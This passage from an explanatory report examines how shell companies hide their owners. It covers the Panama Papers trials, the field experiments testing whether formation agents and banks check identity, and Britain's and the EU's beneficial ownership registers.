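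The main trial, in April 2024, combined the Panama Papers and Car Wash charges. Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence for Mossack, Fonseca and three others, but asked the judge to acquit three defendants, according to ICIJ. Fonseca died in May. On 28 June Judge Baloísa Marquínez acquitted all 28 remaining defendants.

She acquitted the defendants largely for lack of proof. Prosecutors had presented electronic records from the firm's servers as paper printouts, and could not show an unbroken chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence since investigators collected it. According to JURIST's *Panama court acquits all defendants in “Panama Papers” and “Car wash” cases* (2024), they also lacked hash values, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If investigators calculate a hash when they copy a server and get the same code later, they can show that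 nobody has changed the copy. Marquínez found the remaining evidence inconclusive without those records. On the Car Wash charges, she found that prosecutors had not proved that illicit money from Brazil had entered Panama's financial system to hide its origin.

The prosecutors appealed and lost. On 10 August 2026 the Superior Court for the Liquidation of Criminal Cases upheld the acquittals in a 118-page ruling, according to Newsroom Panama's *The Closure of the Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases* (2026). The defendants are therefore entitled to be treated as innocent of those charges. The rulings do not show that the journalists' investigation was a hoax, because rejecting printouts that nobody can authenticate is different from finding that somebody made them up. ICIJ's *Panama’s new president labels Panama Papers a ‘hoax’* (2024) reports the president's claim that it was one.

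German prosecutors had more success with a narrower case. In 2026 a Cologne court convicted Christoph Zollinger, a former co-owner of the firm, of aiding and abetting tax evasion. The indictment listed 50 offshore companies and a tax loss of about €13 million. According to ICIJ's *Former co-owner of Panama Papers law firm convicted*, the court found that Zollinger and his accomplices had set up companies "in a factory-like manner", a phrase that recalls Fonseca's defence. Zollinger received a sentence of one year and nine months on probation. He had admitted the offence, which probably spared the prosecutors many of the difficulties that defeated prosecutors in Panama. The German prosecutors dropped a charge of forming criminal organisations.

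Banks and their employees have been punished too. The leaked files named Sergey Roldugin, a cellist and old friend of Vladimir Putin, as the controller on paper of a Panamanian company that acquired the rights to a $200 million loan for $1. In April 2026 Switzerland's highest court upheld the convictions of four former employees of Gazprombank's Swiss subsidiary. Bundesgericht's *Mangelnde Abklärungen zur Kontenberechtigung von russischem Cellisten* (2026) reports that they had not done enough to check whether a Russian cellist close to Putin was the beneficial owner of accounts that two foreign companies opened in 2014. The bank had a person's name on file, but that is of little use if the person could not plausibly own the money. La Prensa's *Mossack Fonseca* reports that New York's financial regulator also fined Swedbank $50 million in 2026 for refusing to cooperate with information requests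 about the Panama Papers.

ICIJ estimated in 2026 that governments had recovered at least $1.3 billion in tax directly because of the investigation. It considers that an undercount because many countries publish no figure. In 2025, CBC put the total at nearly $2 billion. If CBC, a Canadian broadcaster, was counting in Canadian dollars, the two estimates are close. India's tax authorities have identified about $1.4 billion in undisclosed investments linked to the Panama Papers, but they have yet to collect the sums due, so that figure does not count as money recovered.

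The two places with the most Mossack Fonseca companies also changed their rules. Panama now requires law firms to identify and verify a company's ultimate owner. A 2017 law in the British Virgin Islands requires formation agents to report real owners to the authorities.

### How typical was Mossack Fonseca?

Appearing in the files is not evidence of a crime. The actor Jackie Chan had at least six companies with the firm, and reporters found no sign that he used them improperly. ICIJ states in its public database that offshore companies have legitimate uses and that inclusion does not imply wrongdoing.

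Nobody can calculate a crime rate from the leak. The reporters identified at least 33 people and companies that the US government had blacklisted, a tiny number compared with the 214,488 entities in the files. But nobody investigated all the entities, and reporters focused on presidents and suspected criminals. The true proportion of customers with something illegal to hide could be far higher than the published cases suggest.

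*The Puppet Masters* (2011), a study by the anti-corruption programme StAR, started from the crimes instead. It examined 213 cases of large-scale corruption from 1980 to 2010 and found that 150 involved at least one company or similar legal structure that hid the owner. This is strong evidence that corrupt officials find such companies useful. It does not show that most hidden owners are corrupt, because the study looked only at corruption cases. It could also include only cases that had come to light, so it may have missed the officials who hid their money best.

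The Pandora Papers, which ICIJ and its partners published in 2021, make it more plausible that Mossack Fonseca was simply the firm whose files leaked, rather than an unusually careless one, because they came from 14 providers and also revealed the hidden holdings of politicians. Univision reports that most of the former Latin American heads of state in that leak had used either the Panamanian law firm Alemán, Cordero, Galindo & Lee or Trident Trust in the British Virgin Islands. Nearly 100 companies that Mossack Fonseca used to manage had moved to other providers after 2016, much as Global Witness predicted, and their owners had little trouble making the switch.

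Even 14 providers are not a random sample, and leaked files mostly concern customers whom an agent accepted. An agent that turned away a suspicious stranger after one email may have kept no file on that person, so leaks are much better evidence of how agents treated existing customers than of how often they refused new ones.

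## How often do formation agents and banks ask who the customer is?

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley and other political scientists tested how formation agents respond to strangers. In 2011 and 2012, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to buy a company, and counted the answers. They have since repeated the test and tried a similar one on banks.

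### The invented customers

The team made up 21 customers, all consultants, because consulting is a plausible reason to want a company and a common cover story for dirty money. In a typical email, the consultant said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, then asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent would need.

Eight of the customers came from rich countries with little perceived corruption, such as Sweden and New Zealand. A plain email from one of them was the placebo, the baseline for every other version. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or the Palestinian territories who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other emails came from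 the eight low-risk customers, with an extra sentence or two. Some mentioned the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rule that agents must identify their customers, some added that breaking it could bring penalties, and some offered to pay a premium for confidentiality.

The researchers randomly assigned each agent a version of the email. If they had sent the terrorism emails mainly to Nevada and the placebo mainly to Jersey, they could not have told whether a difference in the answers came from the email or the place. Random assignment spreads strict and careless agents roughly evenly across the versions, so a large difference in the answers very probably comes from the wording.

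Two assistants classified each answer separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. An agent who asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, usually a passport, counted as compliant. One who asked for weaker proof, such as an ordinary scan, was partially compliant, and one who offered a company without asking for any identity document was non-compliant. The other categories were refusal and no reply. The team wrote again to agents who had not answered after about a week, and repeated the question about documents if a reply did not address it.

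"Non-compliant" here means falling short of the FATF standard, which is not always illegal. Griffith University's *New rules fail to clean out dirty money* (2012) calls the companies on offer "illegal shell companies", but the United States did not license or regulate formation agents at the time, so an American agent who asked for no identification may well have acted legally.

### What the agents asked for

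Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including the 22% who asked for no identity documents at all. One American agent needed only a name for the new company. Another agent, answering the terrorism version, offered to register the company anonymously and added, "We can do that for an extra $25."

These agents offered companies to people who did not exist. Because they did not ask for a document, they had little chance of noticing, and they would have had no better chance of noticing that a customer was software.

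Both percentages leave out unanswered emails, which also take up a customer's time. Findley and colleagues therefore calculated the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of agents a customer must approach to get one offer of an untraceable company, meaning an offer that requires no identity documents. It equals one divided by the non-compliant share of all emails sent. In the main international sample, which included only 63 American agents, that share was 8.4%, so the count was about 12.

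If each approach has an independent 8.4% chance of succeeding, a shopper needs about 12 approaches on average to get an offer. About half of shoppers would get one within eight approaches, but roughly a third would still have none after 12. Sending a dozen emails takes very little time or money, so this is a weak barrier.

The team ran a separate experiment on 1,722 agents in the United States. American agents left 77.3% of the emails unanswered, compared with 49.3% in the international sample. But 41.5% of those who replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% internationally. These differences nearly cancel out, and the Dodgy Shopping Count for the United States is 10.9. Many of the unanswered emails went to business lawyers, only 16.6% of whom replied, compared with 55.5% of specialist incorporation services. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents asked for certified documents. Agents in Delaware,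 Nevada and Wyoming, who are especially likely to sell to foreigners, were among the most likely to ask for nothing.

### Stricter checks in tax havens

The researchers also found that agents in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives the first experiment's Dodgy Shopping Count as more than 25 for offshore centres, 12 for developing countries and around 10 for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States did especially badly, although they had helped to write the standard.

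*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found that tax havens performed best. In tax havens, 36.5% of emails led to a request for certified identification, compared with 13.3% in OECD countries and 9.6% in developing countries. Offers that required no photo identification, the most serious failure, made up 4.8% of outcomes in tax havens, 13.1% in OECD countries and 7.9% in developing countries. Developing countries did better than OECD countries on this second measure partly because their agents ignored more than half of the emails.

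Allred and colleagues wrote that a criminal could succeed within four attempts on average, far fewer than 12. They counted partially compliant agents as failures too, which brings the failure rate to about a quarter of all emails. But an agent who keeps an uncertified passport scan can at least show it to the police. If only the agents who wanted no photo identification count as failures, 203 of 2,280 emails succeeded, or about one in 11.

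The 2017 paper's emails went out between March 2011 and July 2012 from the same eight low-risk countries, so it almost certainly reanalyses much of the original experiment and should not be counted as independent confirmation. The same is probably true of *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), which covers 1,264 firms.

Allred and colleagues suggest that small tax havens comply because their economies depend on selling companies and FATF can blacklist them. Their follow-up survey offers some support, since firms in tax havens were more likely to know that the global standard existed. About 70% of all firms surveyed did not know. FATF's country grades were a poor guide to what agents did. Its grade for rules on identifying company owners explained less than 4% of the variation between firms, and its grades for two related rules explained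 almost none.

Mossack Fonseca's ignorance about its Seychelles companies doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about tax havens, because the experimenters wrote to agents directly, as unknown customers, while most of Mossack Fonseca's orders came through middlemen.

### Which emails changed the answers

The table gives the results for the international sample as percentages of all emails sent. The last column gives the Dodgy Shopping Count for each version, calculated from the numbers Findley and colleagues published.

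| Version of the email | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID | Refusal | No reply | Approaches per offer without ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 11.1 | 44.9 | 11.5 |
| FATF rule | 16.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 48.6 | 11.2 |
| Rule and penalties | 15.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 49.6 | 13.2 |
| Premium | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 | 12.3 | 49.9 | 16.6 |
| Corruption | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 53.6 | 11.3 |
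| Terrorism | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 58.1 | 18.5 |

Telling agents about the rule did not make them more likely to follow it, even when the email mentioned penalties. This suggests that ignorance of the rule is not the main reason agents break it, but the evidence is not conclusive because the information came from a customer who plainly hoped to avoid the rule.

The corruption result is harder to interpret, because compliance can fall for two reasons. Suppose 20 out of 100 agents would ask an ordinary customer for a certified passport. If five of them delete the email because the customer looks corrupt, compliance drops to 15%, but nobody has relaxed a check and the customer has fewer agents to choose from. If the five instead offer him a company without asking for a passport, compliance also drops to 15%, but he has five more agents willing to sell him an untraceable company.

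Most of the change in responses to the corruption version seems to come from agents deleting the email. Non-replies rose by almost nine percentage points, while offers without identification hardly changed. Among agents who replied, the share asking for certified identification fell only from 34% to 33%. This comparison is weaker than the others, because agents who answered a suspicious email may differ from those who answered the placebo.

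Findley, Nielson and Sharman called the drop in compliance alarming in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014). The steady number of offers that required no identification is a better reason for alarm, because a procurement consultant from Uzbekistan who wanted secrecy could get an untraceable company about as easily as a consultant from Sweden.

Agents were more cautious with the terrorism version. Fewer replied, fewer offered a company without identification, and the Dodgy Shopping Count rose from 11.5 to 18.5. Refusals did not increase, so most of the extra caution came from agents not replying. The caution also had limits, as the $25 offer shows.

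Offering to pay a premium reduced requests for certified identification from 18.9% to 14.2%. The researchers conclude that money encouraged agents to ignore the rules, and some agents may have accepted weaker proof. But agents also became less likely to offer a company without any identification, so paying extra did not make a fully anonymous company easier to get.

Allred and colleagues also tested a message in which the customer appealed to the agent as a fellow "reputable" businessman who wanted to do the right thing, but still asked to avoid disclosure. It had no significant effect on compliance overall, but in tax havens it raised refusals from 5.7% to 14.5%. Mentioning penalties in tax havens cut requests for certified identification from 39.8% to 23.6%, apparently because many careful agents stopped replying. In OECD countries, none of the messages about the rules had a significant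 effect.

### How much an email can prove

The team broke off contact once an agent had explained its requirements, so an agent might have asked for a passport later, when the customer tried to pay. Allred and colleagues explain that Sharman had examined this possibility in an earlier study. He pursued 45 firms to the final step and bought companies in his own name in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. None of the firms changed its requirements along the way. The sample is small, but agents also told the researchers in interviews that they have a commercial reason to list their requirements at the start, since surprises delay the sale.

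In Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, Sharman describes two more purchases, made in 2012 by a journalist from NPR, the American public radio network. The agent in Belize asked for identification before registering a company named Unbelizable, while the agent in Delaware supplied one named Delawho? without asking questions. Two purchases cannot establish a rate, but they fit the pattern in the emails and did produce real companies.

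Agents may have ignored an email because they distrusted the customer, or because they were busy, served only local clients or had stopped trading. The team therefore sent the silent firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business and helped international customers. Fewer than 5% answered, so most of the silence in the baseline was probably not a reaction to suspicious customers. But the email itself is the most likely cause of the extra silence in the terrorism version, because the emails were assigned at random.

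The sample also has weaknesses, because no complete list of formation agents exists and the researchers relied heavily on internet searches. Allred and colleagues think that agents who are hard to find are more likely to break the rules. If so, the experiment understates the problem, but this plausible explanation is untested. The researchers also wrote only in English, which may have increased the number of non-replies from firms that disliked writing in it, especially outside the richer countries.

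### The same test ten years later

Governments have tightened many rules since 2012. The team ran a second round in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches to formation agents, and Findley and colleagues found no improvement over the first. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of all approaches, which lowered the worldwide Dodgy Shopping Count from about 11 to 10. Requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%.

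However, refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Refusals and full checks together made up about 20% of outcomes in both rounds. Agents may have become more willing to turn strangers away and less willing to check them.

The decline is too small to rely on. The researchers searched more thoroughly for agents the second time, and some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had closed while others had opened. The figures were also preliminary, and the percentages for the second round add up to 101. Still, the results suggest that a decade of new rules had not made untraceable companies much harder to buy. Public ownership registers spread during those years, but the experiment recorded only whether agents asked for identity documents, so it could not measure the registers' effect.

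The same paper compares the first round with a database of financial secrecy and anti-money-laundering rules in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. Jurisdictions with stricter rules in 2010 tended to have more compliant agents, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation. This relationship is modest, though the authors call it relatively strong, and it does not show that the rules caused the behaviour. The most important exception was the United States, where agents did much worse than the country's written rules would suggest. British agents also did somewhat worse than their country's rules would suggest, and worse than agents in the leading offshore centres among Britain's territories and dependencies.

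### Banks

A strict bank could make up for a careless formation agent. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) tested banks by asking about 5,000 of them around the world to open accounts for shell companies. They sent 15,563 emails, waiting three months between emails to the same bank.

Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time the researchers used real companies and their own names, but did not mention that they were running a study. The beneficial owner was one of the three professors. The team set up 12 entities to represent different risks. Companies in Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline, and others were in Britain, Delaware and California. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, while Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented a high risk of corruption. A trust and a company in Pakistan were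 meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. The Pakistani company's registration was still pending after two years, which the researchers disclosed in their emails.

The researchers also varied the text at random. Some emails mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some stressed that the owner wanted to keep his identity secret. The stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, figures taken from the professors' real research projects.

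FATF tells banks to use a "risk-based approach", which means checking risky customers more thoroughly than ordinary ones. Most versions of the email made little difference to how banks responded. The team had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and they had expected banks to respond strongly to risk. Banks were more likely to ignore or refuse the Pakistani entities and the customer who demanded secrecy, but they did not check them more closely. They asked tax-haven companies for the owner's identification less often, the opposite of what the standard is meant to achieve. A sixty-fold difference in turnover had no significant effect, so greed does not explain the results well.

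The team also asked roughly 7,000 formation agents and similar firms to help the companies get accounts. These firms reacted even less to risk than the banks did.

Findley and colleagues think that banks follow "organizational scripts", or fixed routines for dealing with every new customer. An employee who works through a checklist can ask for a passport every time but has little room to judge whether a company from Papua New Guinea deserves a second look. Findley, Nielson and Sharman were more cautious in their summary of the published version, *Banking bad?* (2024), where they wrote that the results "may be consistent" with this explanation. Findley and colleagues report a similar complaint from David Lewis, then the executive secretary of FATF, who said in 2019 that anti-money-laundering checks too often become "a tick-box process".

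Non-response is an even bigger problem in this experiment than in the tests of formation agents, because banks replied to only 22.7% of the emails. About 75% of the banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless enquiry, which suggests that most of them do not answer emails from strangers abroad. The researchers then telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied, and more than three-quarters were unreachable. The results therefore describe the minority of banks that answer such emails. A foreign shell company may well end up using one of those banks, but the results are little guide to how banks treat a customer who walks into a local branch.

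After sending an encouraging email, a bank also has more left to do before completing the transaction than a formation agent does. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reported that banks "turn a blind eye and accept customers" who may pose a high risk. That goes beyond the evidence, because a compliance officer could still reject the application once the documents arrived. The researchers planned to open some accounts and move money between them, but their reported results come from the emails.

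Evidence from inside banks supports the same conclusion, however. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Britain's financial regulator, in which more than half the banks had failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customers were "very nice".

About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the beneficial owner's, and would have accepted those of the representative who wrote the email. If Tom, the nominee director of Larch Row, applied to a bank with this policy, an employee could copy his passport and complete the checklist without ever hearing of Ana.

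## What have ownership registers in Britain and the European Union achieved?

A bank employee who copied Tom's passport might still learn about Ana from an ownership register, an official record of companies' beneficial owners. EU law has required member states to set up such registers since 2015, and Britain has had one since 2016. Britain lets anyone read its register, and in 2025 it began checking the identities of the people listed. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that member states cannot be required to open their registers to everyone.

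### How a register works

The company must identify and report its beneficial owners, whom Britain calls "people with significant control". *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a guide from Companies House, the British registry, says they may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions. A retired relative who owns nothing but still approves a family firm's major decisions could qualify.

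The EU will apply a single definition of a beneficial owner from July 2027, under a regulation that Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) reproduces and explains. Anyone with 25% or more of the shares, votes or rights to profits is a beneficial owner, and so is anyone who controls the company. Control usually means holding more than half the votes, but a person with no shares can also have it. The company must look for both kinds of owner at the same time, rather than stopping when it finds a large shareholder.

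If four founders each own exactly a quarter of a company, all four are beneficial owners under the EU rule, which covers holdings of 25% or more. None of them meets Britain's shareholding test, which requires more than 25%, although one might qualify because of some other power.

Under the EU regulation, companies must report changes within 28 days and check their information at least once a year. Banks and other firms with customer due diligence duties must check what a customer tells them against the register. If a bank concludes that the register is wrong, it must ask the customer to correct it within 14 days. Transparency International EU recommends Latvia's register as a model because it shows the full chain of companies between a business and its owners, with dates of birth and passport or identity numbers.

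### Larch Row on the register

Suppose that Ana's country adopts the EU definition, and that Larch Row is now 40% owned by Fern Holdings, an invented company, and 20% owned by each of three investors. Ana owns 60% of Fern. Multiplying the two percentages gives her 24% of Larch Row, just below the threshold. The regulation still makes her a beneficial owner, because she controls Fern and Fern owns more than 25% of Larch Row.

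Ana then sells some of her Fern shares to the other shareholders, leaving her with exactly half of Fern. She no longer has a majority, and her indirect stake in Larch Row falls to 20%. If nobody else reaches 25% and nobody controls the company in another way, Larch Row can truthfully and lawfully report that it has no beneficial owner, and a stranger can't learn from the register whose money is in the company. Its bank must record that it found no beneficial owner and identify the senior managers instead, so it checks Tom.

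In a dishonest version of the same story, the three investors have each signed a declaration of trust in Ana's favour. She therefore owns 60% through them and 20% through Fern, or 80% in all. Larch Row's report is now false, because the legal test is who ultimately owns the company, regardless of who holds the shares on paper. But it looks the same as the honest report, and an investigator would need the declarations of trust to tell them apart.

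The register does put Ana at greater risk. When her country recorded only directors and shareholders, she could hide behind nominees without anyone lying to the registry. Now somebody has to conceal her from the registry, and prosecutors may find that easier to prove than whatever crime the company was meant to hide.

### The international standard and its rules on nominees

FATF sets the international standard on company ownership in its Recommendation 24. Its evaluations found that countries were generally not doing enough to stop people misusing companies, and it tightened the standard in March 2022. According to FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022), countries should make companies keep information on their beneficial owners. A public body should hold it too, unless the country has another mechanism that gives authorities equally efficient access. The information must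 be verified and up to date. Countries must also ban new bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate.

Recommendation 24 gives countries a choice of ways to deal with nominees. Nevis FSRC, a Caribbean regulator, reproduces the text in *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024). One option is to make nominee directors and shareholders tell the company and the registry that they are nominees and who they act for. The public should be able to see that a person is a nominee. Another option is to license nominees.

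If Tom complied with the disclosure rule, a stranger could see that he was a nominee and the authorities could see that he acted for Ana. Licensing would suit a professional like Tom, who needs to stay in business. Neither option does much about informal nominees, such as a brother-in-law who directs one company as a favour and tells nobody.

### Britain's unchecked register

For most of its history, Companies House published what companies sent it and had no power to check whether it was true. Its register has included directors named Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. Plausible false entries do more harm, because a fraudster who registers a company at a stranger's address or in a stranger's name leaves that person to deal with letters from creditors and investigators.

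The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House, the UK's company registry, a duty to promote the accuracy of the register and to prevent companies from acting unlawfully. Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024) states that the registry gained its first new powers on 4 March 2024, which let it question new filings, remove false information and share more data with the police. The government's June 2026 announcement, *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, reports that the registry has removed 151,000 company addresses since then.

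Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives 145,000 as the number of addresses removed in a single year. That is probably a mistake, because the registry's head of intelligence said in May that it had removed that many since March 2024. The report also says that the registry removed personal data from 77,900 incorporation documents because someone had used it without consent. That total probably also covers more than one year.

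### Compulsory identity checks

Since 18 November 2025, nobody can register a British company until its directors have verified their identities, and an existing company cannot appoint an unverified director. A new person with significant control has 14 days to verify. Directors and controllers already on the register had to verify over the following year, around the date of their company's confirmation statement, an annual filing that confirms its details. Companies also no longer have to keep their own lists of directors and controllers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), so the central register matters more.

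People can verify their identity through the government's online login service or pay a formation agent, accountant or solicitor to do it. Such a firm must first register as an "authorised corporate service provider", which requires it to be based in the UK and to have a UK body supervising its compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. *Companies House identity verification*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, warns that the firm takes full legal responsibility for its checks and can face suspension, financial penalties or prosecution if those checks are inadequate. By the end of March 2026, these firms had carried out 783,000 verifications, compared with 3 million through the government service.

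About a fifth of the checks therefore depend on businesses that earn money from the people they are checking. The field experiments give some reason to worry about this, since many agents who replied to an invented customer did not ask for proper identification. British agents now have more to lose, at least if somebody inspects their work. A registry that finds one bad agent can also uncover thousands of suspect companies. The annual report describes three connected firms that helped overseas clients register British companies in bulk. Investigators found that more than 11,000 companies had gone onto the register without proper checks, many with no real presence in the UK, and the High Court wound up the three firms.

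The rules still have gaps. Spotlight on Corruption pointed out in June 2026 that the government had set no timetable for checking limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies that control other companies. People who file documents for companies will not have to verify their identity before the end of 2027, according to the accountants PKF Francis Clark (2026).

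More seriously, the check establishes who a person is but not whether that person runs the company. Lu Zhang, the Burger King cook who directed SP Trading on paper, was a real woman who would presumably have passed it. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that criminals had used social media to find people in a Northern Irish community and pay them for personal details, which the criminals then used to set up companies. Identity checks make it harder to use someone's name without their knowledge, but they are much less useful when that person has agreed to take part for a fee. Software would need a cooperative human to control a British company, just as a fraudster does.

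In its business plan for 2026 to 2027, Companies House lists people who hide behind "front directors" among its enforcement targets. To find them, it will need evidence from outside the identity check, such as one person holding hundreds of directorships or many companies sharing an address, the same clues that exposed GT Group in New Zealand.

### Compliance and penalties

Many people left verification until late. At the end of June 2026, 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told Companies House that their identity was verified, according to official figures quoted by Geary (2026) in *Millions of directors still unverified*. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that by 11 November 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another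 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts people and the second counts companies.

The registry had about 5.5 million companies in March 2026, so the 11.9% that had not complied would come to roughly 650,000. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) rounds compliance up to "around 90%" of live companies. It also reports more than 12 million verified appointments, a figure that counts a person who sits on ten boards ten times. The registry expected the whole exercise to involve only 6 to 7 million people.

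Companies House has started enforcement by sending letters. It sent 983,000 between November 2025 and May 2026, and 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default in May, according to figures Spotlight on Corruption obtained through a freedom of information request. Companies House says that every company will have complied or be on a path to compliance or enforcement by the end of March 2027. It also plans to mark the public record of those who miss their deadline.

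The Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions for identity offences in September 2026. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes three directors of two small companies. Jill White and Modinat Banjo had carried on as directors without verifying their identities, and the court fined them £166 and £80 respectively. Marc Dillon had verified his own identity but let White continue, and was fined £307. All three also had to pay costs and a surcharge. White and Banjo had verified by the time they came to court, and nothing in the announcement suggests that either was hiding anything. These cases may persuade other late directors to comply, but they do not test how the system handles a determined criminal.

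Financial penalties have been small as well. In the year to March 2026 the registry imposed 703 penalties on companies that had not filed a confirmation statement, totalling £176,000, or about £250 each. A launderer could treat that as a business expense, although losing the company or the right to be a director would be more serious.

A separate register covers overseas entities that own British property. Its penalties are larger, but the registry has struggled to collect them. During the year it imposed one penalty, reversed 19 and wrote off about £7 million in debts. Most of the owners are abroad, so the registry's main remedy is to put a charge on the property and wait for a sale.

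### What the British numbers can measure

The annual report contains some evidence that the new powers stop bad filings. Companies House blocked 26,797 suspicious filings in 2025–26, up from 10,588 the year before. The 2025–26 total included 9,556 applications to form a company, about four times as many as in the previous year but still only around 1% of the applications it received. The increase could reflect better detection, more attempts, or both, and nobody knows how many bad applications got through.

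New registrations rose by 1.7%, from 801,871 to 815,280, which suggests that identity checks did not deter large numbers of founders. This is reassuring for honest businesses, but the comparison is crude because verification was compulsory for only the last four and a half months of the year. The figures also don't show whether criminals moved to limited partnerships, which the checks do not yet cover, or to companies in other countries. Dissolutions rose by 8%, and the registry's own clean-up and ordinary business failures may each explain some of that increase.

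The registry has also helped with investigations. It referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service during the year, which led to 14 completed investigations. The High Court wound up five companies in the public interest. Companies House also supplied intelligence to a national police operation against money laundering in October 2025, in which officers visited 2,734 premises, arrested 924 people and seized more than £10.7 million. Every British police force took part, and some of the arrests would surely have happened without the register.

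Verification has led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, and the registry has found 14,000 wrong addresses for people with significant control. These are improvements, but a corrected address is of limited use if the person living there is a nominee. Companies House also cites an estimate that verifying everyone would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year to users of the register. That estimate is a forecast from October 2024, before compulsory verification began.

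None of these figures has a comparison group. A convincing study would compare companies that had to verify early with similar ones that had to verify later, or follow the types of company that the rules left out. The staggered deadlines make the first comparison possible, at least for short-term effects. So far, Britain has good evidence of how many people have complied but only weak evidence of how much crime the register has prevented.

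### The 2022 ruling against public access

When the EU first required ownership registers in 2015, members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest" to see them. *Striking a balance*, a paper from Open Ownership, a group that promotes ownership transparency, explains that the law gave countries little guidance on what this meant. Investigative journalists and campaign groups often could not get access, or could not use the data effectively when they did. In 2018, two years after the Panama Papers, the EU dropped the condition and told member states to open the registers to everyone.

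Lawmakers expected public access to the registers to help the press and campaigners find suspicious companies, and to deter criminals who feared for their reputations. They limited what the public could see and allowed countries to hide an owner's details in exceptional cases, such as a risk of kidnapping or blackmail.

On 22 November 2022, in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule that gave everybody access to ownership information. The case arose from two disputes in Luxembourg. A company called Sovim and WM, the beneficial owner of a property company, had asked the registry to keep ownership information from the general public, and it refused. The Court's press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), explains that the rule interfered with the rights to private life and data protection more than was strictly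 necessary or proportionate to its aim. Luxembourg Business Registers suspended public access on the day of the ruling.

The privacy argument against public ownership registers is serious. A blackmailer or a violent former husband can look up what somebody owns as easily as a reporter can, and nobody can withdraw the information once strangers have copied it. Most people on the register have done nothing wrong. The exemptions help only those who realise they are in danger and can prove it, and they work best if granted before anyone has looked the person up.

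One reply is that a register can stay open to the public while publishing less about each person. Since July 2025, Britain has let people apply to hide details such as a home address, signature or date of birth, and by March 2026 the registry had approved 9,790 of 15,382 applications. This would not satisfy someone who, like WM, objects to being listed as an owner at all.

Supporters of open registers can also point out that outsiders notice things officials miss. Woods, the former detective, did not need permission to connect SP Trading's nominees with GT Group. People can also search an open register for their own names and may find that a fraudster has made them a director. If victims must first prove an interest in a particular company, they may never learn that the company exists.

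The Court did accept that journalists and civil society organisations connected with fighting money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data, in a passage quoted in Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0*. The ruling is persuasive against giving everyone the same access, but it offers little support to a government that denies journalists access.

### Access by legitimate interest

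Access after the ruling depended heavily on the country. A year later, journalists in Germany had to register, log in and justify every request with evidence of their professional role, according to Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers*. An answer could take 24 hours or several weeks. A reporter tracing a chain of five companies might have to wait five times, because they could not know which company to ask about next until the previous answer arrived.

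A 2024 directive is meant to prevent this. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that countries must presume that journalists, campaigners and academics have a legitimate interest if their work is connected with money laundering or the crimes behind it. People in these groups should get general access to the register, without having to argue each case. The first deadline was 10 July 2025. By September, 11 member states, including Germany, Italy and Sweden, had not confirmed that they had met it, according to Law360 (2025).

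A directive meant to widen access has led some countries to close or restrict registers that were still open to the public. Czechia closed its register in December 2025 until it could put the new procedures in place, according to Kyckr, a company that sells business-register data. Estonia restricted its register in July 2026, as its e-Business Register announced in *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*.

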